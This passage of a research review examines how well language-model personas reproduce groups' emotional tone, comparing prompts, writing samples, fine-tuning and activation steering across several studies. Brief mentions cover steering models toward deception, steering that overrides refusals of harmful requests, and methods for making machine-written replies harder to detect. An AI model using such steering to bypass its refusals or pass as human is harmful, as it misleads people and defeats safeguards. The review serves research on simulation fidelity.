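The closest extension uses much longer persona prompts. In *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, play 267 invented Americans and 270 invented Canadians. The personas wrote social media posts about two events of 2022, the Supreme Court ruling that overturned *Roe v. Wade* and the launch of the 988 suicide hotline. Every prompt gave the persona's demographics and stance on the event, and fuller versions added details such as personality traits and moral foundations. The researchers compared the posts with the reaction buttons that Facebook users of different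 ages, genders and political leanings had clicked for links about the same events.

Anger was again too low. On the court ruling, it even fell as the prompts became more detailed, from an average score of 0.227 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with demographics alone to 0.100 with the fullest prompts. Between the same two kinds of prompt, sadness rose from 0.100 to 0.566 and fear from 0.060 to 0.457.

The drop in anger is surprising because the fullest prompts included hints about the persona's emotions. The researchers calculated these hints with a formula that raises anger, disgust, sadness and fear by the same amount when a persona opposes an event. GPT-4o-mini's posts became sadder and more fearful, but not angrier. Evidently, a more detailed description of a person can make a model's writing more emotional without adding the emotion that was missing. The exact level of anger is uncertain because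 the paper also gives averages of about 0.24 for each country but no more than 0.049 for any of the six types of community the personas belonged to, and it doesn't explain the difference.

The political pattern differed from the one in the pandemic tweets. On Facebook, left-leaning audiences reacted to news of the ruling with more anger, and right-leaning audiences with less anger and more "Haha" reactions. The left-leaning personas were also angrier, while the right-leaning personas mostly sounded less emotional and did not replace anger with mockery. This suggests that models don't portray conservatives as angrier on every subject, but Marigliano and colleagues had built part of this result into the prompts. The prompts specified each persona's stance, and the same formula lowers anger for personas who support an event, as conservatives would after a ruling that was a victory for them.

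Facebook reactions are also a poor substitute for people's own writing. Clicking an angry face takes less effort than writing an angry post, and someone who is afraid has no matching button. Marigliano and colleagues therefore compare broad patterns between groups instead of matching emotions one by one, so their results can't show whether GPT-4o-mini would reach the partisan baseline. They found that the highly conservative personas and the older personas varied too little. The Canadian personas expressed more sadness about the ruling and the American personas more fear, but the researchers didn't compare the two countries' Facebook reactions to see whether this was realistic.

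*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) also found an association between conservatives and anger, this time in posts by language models acting as social media users. Conservative posts expressed more anger and disgust, liberal posts more joy, and moderate posts the most optimism. This order matches the labels' effect on the tweets about mask mandates. These comparisons are among the models' own posts, so they do not show whether any of them sound like real people.

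On Reddit, the narrowness shows up in opinions. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) had GPT-4 write comments as users of two forums from the 2016 election, one for Hillary Clinton's supporters and one for Donald Trump's. The prompts included what each user had written before. In the Clinton forum, 11.0 percent of users had a history of opposing the forum's candidate, as did 22.3 percent in the Trump forum, but GPT-4 wrote almost no dissenting comments. Real comments in the forums were mostly neutral about the candidates. GPT-4 apparently wrote what one would expect of the forum, even when a user's earlier writing suggested disagreement. Models may also overuse a few party symbols. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), hashtags such as #MAGA appeared up to 10 to 15 times more often in models' posts than in real users'.

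Two studies go beyond North America, but neither measures the emotional tone of what a model writes. *Political Bias in LLMs* (2024) had models answer a moral foundations questionnaire as liberals, moderates and conservatives, and compared the scores with those of Americans and Koreans. The 2025 version reports that the answers varied a lot when the researchers repeated the questions. A single run with a political persona may therefore not reflect how the model usually responds.

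In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) tested how models react to posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, to play 791 invented people with different values. These personas judged 1,075 posts, each shown once without an author and once under each leader's name, to isolate the effect of the name. The researchers did not tell the model whether a persona was left-wing or right-wing when it judged the posts, but they had separately asked each persona to place itself on a left-right scale.

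Naming Pedro Sánchez (centre-left) or Alberto Núñez Feijóo (centre-right) lowered support for a post by an average of 0.10 on a scale from −1 to +1, and naming Santiago Abascal (radical right) lowered it by 0.19. Personas on the left penalised Sánchez least, and those on the right penalised Feijóo least. In 48 national surveys from 2022 to 2026, Spaniards on the left, in the centre and on the right ranked the three leaders in the same order as the corresponding personas.

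This match concerns order only. Yeste and colleagues don't compare the size of the differences, because the personas' reactions and the survey ratings use different scales. The match holds in every survey up to June 2024, when the model's knowledge ends, but weakens among right-wing respondents from 2025. When a prompt only names a group, the model has to rely on what it learned about that group in training, and the group may have changed since.

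## Steering with writing samples, context and further training

Besides naming a group, developers can steer a model with a description of a particular person, samples of that person's writing, or further training on such writing. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on a single task in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, reply in one sentence to real social media messages as a particular user would.

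The users came from X (250 people), the Reddit forum r/politics (492 people) and Bluesky (59 clusters of similar accounts, which the researchers treated as single users). The researchers had 20 real replies from each user for comparison. Eight of the nine models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and the ninth had 70 billion, so all are well behind the leading models of 2026.

To measure how human the replies looked, the researchers trained a BERT classifier to tell them from messages written by people. They gave it equal numbers of both, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Lower accuracy means the model's replies are harder to detect.

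### Five configurations

The researchers tried five configurations, each of which kept everything from the one before.

| Configuration | What it adds | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A request for a concise reply | Starting point |
| Persona description | GPT-4o's summary of the user's interests and style | None, or slightly higher |
| Writing samples | 10 of the user's earlier replies | About 2 to 6 points lower |
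| Retrieved context | Past posts by the user that resemble the new message | A further 2 to 10 points lower |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on the users' earlier replies | Lower for some models, higher for others |

With persona descriptions, which the researchers treat as the standard method, the classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time for every model on every platform. The descriptions didn't help even though GPT-4o had written them from the users' real replies. The best configuration for each model usually lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 10 percentage points compared with the persona description, and in a few cases by 15 to 20.

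Base models were harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones from the start and mostly stayed so. In their best configurations, detection was at 75 to 85 percent. The 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than the small ones. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap because it made some instruction-tuned models considerably harder to detect and several base models easier to detect.

The gain measured for each step may depend on the order in which the researchers added them. Fine-tuning came last, after the samples and the context had produced their gains, so we don't know what it would have done alone. The retrieved posts are also samples of the user's writing, so the 10 replies might have contributed much less if the researchers had added the posts first.

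In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) separated some of these effects. They had three instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters predict a user's next reply. The prompt included a biography of the user, up to 29 of the user's earlier replies with the posts they answered, both, or neither. Another model had written the biography from the user's earlier replies. They tested each type of prompt with and without fine-tuning the models on the replies of 3,800 other users.

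The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 on English posts from X. Another model turns each predicted and real reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction.

| In the prompt | Length compared with real replies, before fine-tuning | Distance before fine-tuning | Distance after fine-tuning |
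|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.4 times | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 4.9 times | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Earlier replies | 1.1 times | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 1.1 times | 0.420 | 0.397 |

The biography brought the replies closer in meaning but left them almost five times too long. A description can convey what someone believes but apparently not what a post on X looks like, whereas earlier replies convey both. This limit may be why persona descriptions achieved so little in the tests by Pagan and colleagues.

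The fine-tuned model given no information about the user (0.418) did as well as the original model given both the biography and the earlier replies (0.420). Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how people on X reply in general. Adding information about the user reduced the distance by only another 0.021. As with He and colleagues' party labels, a model can improve a good deal without learning much about the specific person or group.

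### What happened to the affect

None of these figures measures affect. Pagan and colleagues compared the content of the replies using Empath, a tool that counts words in 194 categories, such as optimism, affection and politics. They tested whether each model used words from each category significantly more or less than people did. When models were given persona descriptions, positive emotion, affection and optimism were among the categories that differed most often, which fits the excess optimism that He and colleagues saw in models' tweets about masks.

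The richer configurations removed many of these differences. On X, the number of categories that commonly differed fell from about 15–20 to 7, and those 7 came from three of the nine models. On Bluesky, it fell from about 20 to 15, in five models. Differences also decreased on Reddit, but more remained there. Affection and optimism disappeared from the lists of differing categories or remained in only one or two models. Positive emotion still differed on X and Bluesky, and negative emotion still differed on Reddit.

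These counts are only a rough guide to the size of the gap. The published charts list at most 20 categories per platform, so the starting numbers may be too low. A significance test also detects smaller differences when it has more data. Before the richer steering, Bluesky had the fewest differences and Reddit the most, which matches the order of their sample sizes (about 1,200 replies per model for Bluesky, 5,000 for X and 9,800 for Reddit). But sample size can't explain the fall on X, because the researchers used the same users and messages throughout. Empath also counts words without regard to context, so it would probably miss the sarcasm in "what a wonderful idea".

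The other evidence about affect comes from a second classifier, a random forest, which used measurable features such as word count, number of emojis, sentiment and toxicity (how rude or hostile a text is). Researchers can see how much this type of classifier relies on each feature. Toxicity was important to the classifier when models were given persona descriptions, and became even more important on X and Reddit in the best configurations. Pagan and colleagues conclude that steering corrects affect less effectively than other features.

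A random forest's importance scores are shares of a total, so a higher score for toxicity doesn't mean that the gap in toxicity has grown. Suppose that hashtags contribute 60 units to a classifier's success, toxicity 20 and word length 20. Steering then fixes most of the hashtag problem and some of the toxicity problem, which lowers their contributions to 5 and 15. Toxicity now contributes less, but its share has risen from 20 to 37.5 percent. Word length still contributes 20 units, and its share has risen from 20 to 50 percent.

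A rising share therefore means that a gap shrank less than the others, and the gap itself may not have grown. The scores also don't show the direction of a difference, so the models' replies could have been too polite or too hostile. In Pagan and colleagues' analysis of the best configurations, average word length was the strongest marker of machine-written text on all three platforms, although they call affect the clearest marker.

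### Being detectable and having the wrong affect

A model can match a group's emotional tone exactly and still be easy to detect. If its angry replies are as common as people's but never contain typos, a classifier can identify nearly all of them as machine-written.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose a classifier knows only which emotion each reply expresses, and half the replies come from people. Its best possible accuracy is

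1/2 + d/2,

where d is half the sum of the differences between the two emotion distributions, ignoring signs. If 40 percent of people's replies are angry and 30 percent of the model's are, and we only distinguish angry from not angry, d is 0.1 and the best possible accuracy is 55 percent. For the steered model in the earlier example with anger, optimism and fear, which was further from its target group than the group's rivals were, d is 0.3 and the limit is 65 percent. So a serious mismatch in affect may hardly show up in a detection test, and an accuracy of 85 percent may have little to do with affect.

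Two of the base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, were among the hardest models to detect when steered with persona descriptions, but they also had some of the highest numbers of word categories that differed from human writing. After the richer steering, they were two of the three models that still differed from people on X. Someone who chooses a model for its low detection rate could easily get one whose emotional vocabulary is further from people's.

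### Choosing among 20 replies

Developers can also steer a model by having it write several versions and keeping the best one. Pagan and colleagues had each model, in its best configuration, write 20 replies to every message, and tried two ways of choosing among them.

The first was to keep the reply that a random forest scored as most likely to be human. They trained the random forest on other users' data so that it couldn't simply recognise the user. Choosing replies this way usually lowered the BERT classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, and by more than 15 for Apertus, but never to 50 percent. The second was to keep the reply closest in meaning to the user's real one. This shows what the model can write, but it can't be used to predict what someone would say because it requires already having the real reply.

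The second method matters because the researchers found that replies from the richer configurations were harder to detect but less similar in meaning to the real ones. From the persona description to the best configuration, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit, from 0.18 to 0.16 on X, and from 0.34 to either 0.28 or 0.26 on Bluesky (the paper gives both figures). Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and saying what a person would say are competing goals.

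Their selection experiment gives reasons to doubt this trade-off. Choosing the most human-looking reply made detection harder but left the similarity almost unchanged, at 0.17 on X and 0.19 on Reddit. Choosing the reply closest in meaning raised the similarity to 0.32 and 0.36 and generally didn't make the replies easier to detect. If the two goals competed, the two methods should pick the same reply less often than the 5 percent expected by chance. They did so 5 to 10 percent of the time, which suggests that the two qualities are nearly independent.

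The fall in similarity may also be weaker evidence of a change in meaning than it seems. Suppose someone posts that the town library is closing. "It's sad to see our library close" overlaps with almost any reply on the subject, so it will usually get a moderate score. "lol of course they are" sounds more like a person, but it will score poorly unless the real user happened to write something similar. A model that stops restating the topic could therefore score lower without its replies becoming any less fitting. It would help to know how similar two people's replies to the same message are, or two replies that one person might have written, but the researchers don't report this.

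Schwager and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can bring both the wording and the meaning of replies closer to the real ones. In English, it raised Llama 3.1's overlap in wording with the real replies from 0.053 to 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1 and reduced the distance in meaning from 0.420 to 0.397. The other two models also improved on both measures. In German, the wording improved but the meaning hardly changed. In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning corrected the length of the replies, but the distance in meaning grew from 0.579 to 0.605. The researchers suspect that small models are too weak in Luxembourgish to learn more than the outward form of the comments. The Luxembourgish data also came from a different kind of source, the moderated comment section of a news site.

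### Training on a community's own posts

The most direct way to steer a model toward a group is to train it on what the group's members have written. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, did this for six Twitter communities concerned with dieting and body image, including one that promoted eating disorders and one that criticised diet culture. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3 on up to 10,000 tweets from each community, adding 52,000 general examples so that the model would still follow instructions. They compared these copies with the original model, which was given 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. Both wrote tweets on 27 topics.

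They measured emotional alignment almost as He and colleagues had, using the same eleven emotions and the same distance measure but a different classifier. They also specify that they summed the emotion scores over all the tweets, which He and colleagues had left ambiguous. For most of the six communities, the fine-tuned model matched the emotions and toxicity of the real tweets more closely than the model with samples in its prompt did.

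To test whether the models had learned about each particular community, the researchers trained a classifier on real tweets to identify which of the six communities a tweet came from. It correctly identified the community for 74 percent of other real tweets. On the models' tweets, it reached an F1 of 0.53 after fine-tuning and 0.40 with samples in the prompt, where guessing would give about 0.17. So the models learned something specific to each community from the samples, and more from fine-tuning. An annotator who knew these communities also preferred the fine-tuned model's tweet in 248 of 300 pairs.

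The comparison favoured fine-tuning in some ways. The prompt contained far fewer tweets than the training data, and the researchers cut each one off after 20 tokens. For the larger communities, they also kept only the most predictable tweets, which are probably the easiest to imitate. The real tweets rarely mentioned the 27 topics, so some of the remaining emotional difference may come from the difference in topic. Fine-tuning reduced the distance in meaning from the real tweets for five of the six communities, but for the one that discussed weight loss drugs, the distance rose from 0.90 with samples to 1.99 after fine-tuning.

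A more recent study of replies on X, *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, supports the same conclusion, although its measures mix affect with other things. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 8B three of a user's earlier exchanges and had it write the next reply, before and after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Without fine-tuning, its English replies expressed positive emotion too often.

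One of their measures combines affect and moral language with style, bias and complexity. On this measure, fine-tuning raised the similarity to people's replies from 0.84 to 0.90 in English and from 0.79 to 0.80 in German. On another, which combines emotion, sentiment and topic, similarity rose from 0.974 to 0.982 in English and from 0.970 to 0.987 in German. These gains could come entirely from sentence length or topic, so they are weak evidence that the moral or emotional tone improved. The fine-tuned replies were harder to detect than the prompted ones, but a classifier could still identify many of them.

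These results conflict less with those of Pagan and colleagues than they seem to. Münker and colleagues and Schwager and colleagues both fine-tuned instruction-tuned models. In Pagan and colleagues' comparison of nine models, instruction-tuned models also tended to benefit from fine-tuning, and the failures were mostly among base models.

Training can also make a model follow changes in a group's mood. Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, collected tweets from 21,576 British users between November 2019 and June 2020, which included the country's first COVID-19 lockdown. For each of 35 weeks, they trained a small set of extra parameters for the base model Llama 3 8B on that week's tweets. They then asked each weekly version a question about mood from the polling company YouGov and compared the answers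 with those British adults gave in YouGov's surveys. For several emotions, though not all, the model's answers rose and fell with the public's.

A party label can't do this. But a model's estimates can correlate with real emotions over time and still get their level wrong. If the share of frightened people rose from 10 to 30 percent and the model's estimate rose from 1 to 3 percent, the correlation would be perfect. The researchers also measured the weekly versions' answers to a survey question, so tweets written by those versions might have had a different tone.

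### The right amount of sarcasm in the wrong places

A model can match a group's overall affect but express it about the wrong things. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, tested this with two much more capable models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They collected 2,166 news articles posted in 207 Reddit communities during the first year of the pandemic, along with up to five of the most popular comments under each post. The models wrote one comment per post. The models received the article alone, the article and the community's name, or both plus the community's description of itself and an instruction to reason step by step about its values. GPT-5 then labeled the tone of the real and generated comments.

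About 22 percent of the real comments were sarcastic. When Gemini 3.1 was given only the article, 35 percent of its comments were sarcastic. Adding the community's name lowered that to 28 percent, and the fullest prompt lowered it to 22.5 percent. Gemini 2.5's share fell from 37 to 22 percent, so both models ended with an overall rate of sarcasm very close to the real one.

But the comments did not fit the individual articles better. Gemini 3.1's tone matched that of at least one real comment under the same post 31 percent of the time, both with the article alone and with the fullest prompt. For Gemini 2.5, the match rate fell from 36 to 31 percent. The models used the right amount of sarcasm but were no better at using it where the community did. The alignment score from He and colleagues would miss much of this error because it compares totals within each topic. If people were angry about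 one mask rule and relieved about another, a model that reversed the two could still get a perfect score.

The models also tended to be negative about news to which the community had not reacted negatively, whereas He and colleagues had found models too cheerful. Asking for a Reddit-style comment may itself push a model toward sarcasm.

Compared with the article alone, the fullest prompt improved Gemini 3.1's tone match in 88 communities and worsened it in 88, while Gemini 2.5's match improved in 71 and worsened in 103. Each community has only about 11 posts, so a single comment changes its score by about 9 points, and many of these gains and losses may be due to chance. Wen and colleagues tested only prompts, and it is still unknown whether a model trained on a community's own comments would better predict which news makes its members sarcastic.

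## Steering emotional tone through a model's activations

Activation steering lets developers set how much anger or joy a model expresses by adjusting the strength of the steering vector. With prompts and fine-tuning, they rely on the model to infer how much a group's tone requires. Steering requires access to the model's activations, so outside researchers mostly use it on open-weight models.

### How a steering vector works

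A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The method relies on the assumption that properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in this space, so that the activations of angry texts tend to lie further along one direction and those of joyful texts further along another.

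To find the direction for anger, researchers run many angry texts through the model and average the activations. They do the same for texts that express other emotions, and subtract. The version in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* computes, separately for each layer,

v = m(anger) − average of m(joy), m(sadness) and so on,

where m is the mean activation for texts with that emotion. While the model writes, the researchers replace each activation a with

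a + λv.

The coefficient λ is the steering strength. At 0 the model writes as usual, and higher values should make the text angrier.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and there were only three emotions. Angry texts average (3, 1), joyful ones (1, 3) and sad ones (1, 1). The joyful and sad averages have a mean of (1, 2), so the steering vector for anger is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). If the model's current activation is (1, 3), the joyful average, adding the vector at a strength of 0.5 moves it to (2, 2.5), and a strength of 1 moves it to (3, 2). The second number falls because joyful texts are high on it, so steering toward anger also steers away from joy. A strength of 3 gives (7, 0), which is far from the activations of any normal text. The later layers rarely received such inputs in training, which is a likely reason strong steering produces garbled writing.

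The vector picks up any difference between the two sets of texts. If the angry examples are also shorter or more often about politics, steering toward anger will tend to make the output shorter or more political.

Researchers can add the vector at one layer or several. The same strength has a larger effect when they add it at every layer, so a strength of 0.15 in one study may have more effect than a strength of 1 in another.

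### What readers notice

Earlier tests of emotional steering relied on classifiers or a few examples. The German Aerospace Center team that developed the style vectors used human judgments instead. They computed vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 labeled Reddit comments and added them at every layer of a version of Llama 3 8B. The model answered 19 prompts, such as "Compare the quality of coffee and tea", at eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35.

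The 190 participants, all native English speakers, gave more than 7,000 ratings. Each participant read the 48 texts for one prompt and rated, from 0 to 7, how strongly each text expressed each of the six emotions and how comprehensible it was. The table shows the average rating for the emotion the researchers were steering toward.

| Target emotion | Strength 0 | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.35 |
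|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |

Steering toward surprise failed, with ratings falling from 1.47 at strength 0 to 1.18 at strength 0.35. Without steering, joy was the strongest emotion in the model's texts, which fits the excess optimism that He and colleagues found in models' tweets.

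Comprehensibility barely changed up to a steering strength of about 0.15. At higher strengths, it fell fastest for disgust, from 5.70 at 0.15 to 4.66 at 0.25 and 2.77 at 0.35. For anger and fear, it was above 5 at 0.25 and about 4.1 at 0.35. For joy and sadness, it declined slightly.

The researchers conclude that strengths of about 0.15 reliably amplify the target emotion while keeping the text comprehensible. However, at that strength texts steered toward anger got an average anger rating of only 1.63 out of 7. Producing text that readers would call angry requires a higher strength and some loss of clarity. The best setting also differs between emotions. At 0.25, fear was already strong and the text still fairly clear, whereas steering toward disgust had lowered comprehensibility by more than a point.

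The study reports effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors' contributions are set aside. The abstract highlights values of 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, which measure how much the ratings depended on which emotion the researchers had targeted. The values for steering strength are much smaller: 0.291 for disgust, 0.223 for joy, 0.113 for fear, 0.097 for anger, 0.068 for sadness and 0.043 for surprise.

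Those figures probably understate how well steering worked, because they pool all six targets. Stronger steering toward joy makes a text sound less angry, which partly cancels the rise in anger when anger is the target. The interaction between steering strength and target is a better measure, because it shows whether the effect of strength on an emotion's rating depended on the target. It was 0.238 for disgust, 0.179 for fear, 0.125 for joy, 0.117 for anger, 0.098 for sadness and 0.013 for surprise. The effect of strength on comprehensibility was 0.488, larger than its effect on any emotion.

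Steering toward one emotion also changed the others. At a strength of 0.20, the anger vector raised the average anger rating by 1.4 points, but it also raised disgust by 0.9 and sadness and fear by 0.4 each, and lowered joy by 1.4. When an automatic classifier scored the same texts on a scale from 0 to 1, the anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while the disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Researchers relying on this classifier alone might have concluded that the anger vector mostly produced disgust.

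The researchers nevertheless report close agreement between people and the classifier, with an average correlation of 0.776 across the six emotions. Each correlation is based on only eight pairs of averages, one for each strength. These correlations show that the two sets of scores tended to rise together, but not that the classifier measured the level of an emotion correctly or could judge a single text. For anger, the correlation was 0.758 even though the classifier detected so little of it.

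Readers also disagreed a good deal. For the five emotions that responded to steering, the reliability of one person's ratings averaged between 0.24 and 0.43, where 1 means perfect agreement. The averages of ten people's ratings were much more reliable, at 0.71 to 0.87. Many individual readers may therefore miss a change that is clear in the averages.

In the researchers' own examples, steering changes the facts as well as the phrasing, although they describe style as a filter that leaves the facts alone. Asked to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about bacon for breakfast and board games in the evening. With the anger vector, it wrote about children who wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones, and a mother who does the laundry by hand. The steered version hardly sounds furious, but its content has changed. If the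 same happened in a text about abortion or masks, steering the tone could also alter what the text claims.

The team's earlier work used Alpaca, an older model. They report that Llama 3 responded more consistently, with statistically significant effects of both target emotion and steering strength, but the paper has no side-by-side figures for Alpaca, so the size of the improvement is unclear. They also chose an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3 because it responded better to steering than the standard model in early trials, so the standard model might do worse.

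### Where control breaks down

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compares activation steering with persona prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, on 50 behaviours ranging from personality traits to imitations of Marie Curie. To steer the model, Bas and Novak added vectors to the activations at one layer, at strengths from 1 to 20. They had GPT-4.1 score how well the answers expressed each behaviour, from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for both methods.

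| Type of behaviour | Steering | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Unwanted AI behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as vegan advocates or pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak argue that a vector can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge that a particular identity requires. Imitating a political group takes such knowledge, so it is more like imitating a vegan advocate than like shifting neuroticism. A vector that adds anger won't supply the knowledge of what conservatives are angry about. A persona prompt might, and a vector could then strengthen the prompt's weak emotional effect, though Bas and Novak didn't test the two together.

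As steering strength increased, the target behaviour generally became more pronounced and then less so, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Joy ratings in the human evaluation also peaked, at a strength of 0.30. On average, steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and at least 78.6 for persona prompts. These averages cover all the trials, so they probably include strengths that nobody would choose in practice. A well-chosen strength should do less damage. The scores for trait expression, however, may be too high, since Bas and Novak acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may have scored caricatures above subtle, realistic answers.

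A steering vector that works on average can still fail on a particular input. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering in Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering made the target answer more likely on average, but less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behaviour.

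Braun traced the difference to how consistent the examples are. Each example is a pair of texts, one with the behaviour and one without, and the steering vector is the average difference between their activations. If three pairs have differences of (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), which is close to all three. If the differences are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), the second and third cancel out, so the average is (1, 0), a shorter vector at a right angle to both. Behaviours with more consistent examples were easier to steer and had fewer questions on which steering backfired.

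Surprise could be such a case, since both good and bad news surprise people. This would also explain why the amount of data made so little difference in the human evaluation. The surprise vector failed even though it came from 5,839 comments, while the fear vector came from only 814 and was among the most effective.

Better examples may not solve the problem. Braun extracted vectors from seven types of prompt, some with added instructions or sample answers. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others too. He concludes that the model doesn't represent some behaviours as a single direction, so no choice of vector would control them reliably. He tested only the choice between two short answers, and the tone of a whole paragraph may be easier to steer because it depends on many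 words.

Steering also worked better in Braun's tests when examples with and without a behaviour differed more clearly. Bas and Novak, however, found no relation between the size of that difference and how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.045). One possible reason is that Braun measured the difference relative to how much the examples vary. Two groups of texts can be far apart on average and still overlap heavily if each is widely scattered.

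Using the same strength for every text can also make steering fail. A strength that suits a neutral sentence can be too much for one that is already angry. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) varies the strength for each token and layer. The method first records activations on prompts for which the model already shows the target behaviour, and marks out a region that contains 95 percent of them. While the model writes, the method uses the largest strength that keeps the activation inside that region. If no strength would bring the activation inside, the method uses the one that brings it closest.

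They tested this on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In three free-text tests, they scored each method by the share of failed answers that steering corrected, with a negative score if steering made things worse overall. Averaged over the models and tests, their method scored 0.54, compared with 0.32 for a fixed strength of 1 and 0.27 for a fixed strength of 1.5, so steering harder didn't help. Their method's text was slightly less natural than text steered at a strength of 1, with a perplexity (a measure of how unexpected the words are to a language model) of 4.7 rather than 4.3. MERA, which also adapts the strength but doesn't keep activations within a normal range, scored 0.18 with a perplexity of 7.7, and in one example its output broke down into repeating the word "here".

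Almost all of the gain over a fixed strength came from two of the three tests, which concerned made-up facts and a preference for short-term rewards. In the third test, which tried to make the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, a fixed strength of 1 did nearly as well and produced more natural text. Vogels and colleagues did not test emotions. Their method should help keep emotional text readable, but it always picks the largest strength within the limit, so it would push every text toward the strong end of the normal range, whereas real people's texts are spread across it.

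### Tone and sentiment

Steering toward an emotion usually changes whether a text is positive or negative. Often the aim is narrower, such as making a complaint sound more restrained while keeping it a complaint. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models represent how a sentiment is expressed separately from whether it is positive or negative.

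The researchers had GPT-4o describe a good and a bad outcome for each of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. It wrote each description in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences, including specialists and children. This gave 3,536 texts, in pairs that differ only in whether the outcome is good or bad. For each pair, the researchers computed the difference between the activations the two texts produced in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

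Averaged over many events, these differences pointed in almost the same direction for every tone and audience, with cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975. The averages look like a single direction for sentiment, but that shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared length of the difference for individual pairs. As in Braun's study, an average can look much more consistent than the individual examples. After the researchers removed the shared direction, the remainder still reflected the tone and the audience.

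They then used this remainder to steer Llama toward a given tone. In blind comparisons, judges chose the steered text as the better match for the target tone 92.8 percent of the time, and 98.7 percent of the outputs kept the requested positive or negative sentiment. Removing the sentiment direction before steering therefore seems to be a practical way to limit unwanted changes in sentiment.

The check is coarse because a furious complaint and a sad one are both negative, so a vector could turn one into the other and still pass. The four tones are also not emotions, although "enthusiastic" comes close, and a model generated the examples.

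### Emotion vectors in Claude

Most of these experiments used small open-weight models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and asked Claude to write short stories in which characters experience each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and identified a characteristic pattern of activations for each emotion.

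The researchers then confirmed on a large, varied set of documents that these patterns, which they call emotion vectors, track emotional content in the text. Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" because the representations influence the model's behaviour, whether or not anything like a feeling accompanies them. The result suggests that steering tone this way isn't limited to small models and could distinguish many more emotions than the six basic ones.

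The source of the examples may matter, though. Claude wrote the stories, so a vector for anger reflects how Claude depicts an angry character. The German team's vectors come from comments that people wrote on Reddit. If a model misrepresents how people express anger, a vector from its own stories could carry the same error into the steered text.

### More of an emotion or the right mix

None of the five steering experiments compared steered texts with those of a particular human group. They show that readers or automatic judges notice more of the chosen emotion, tone or trait, or that the model more often gives the chosen kind of answer. This is evidence that steering changes the output in the intended direction, but matching a group requires the right amount of each emotion.

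It also requires the right spread across texts. Suppose that 40 of every 100 letters about a library closure would get an anger rating of 5 and the other 60 a rating of 0, for an average of 2. If someone steers a model so that every letter gets a 2, the average is the same, but none of the letters is really angry. A score that compares averages, like the one He and colleagues use, could be the same in both cases. To reproduce the spread, one would have to leave 60 letters alone and steer the other 40 so strongly that the text becomes harder to understand.

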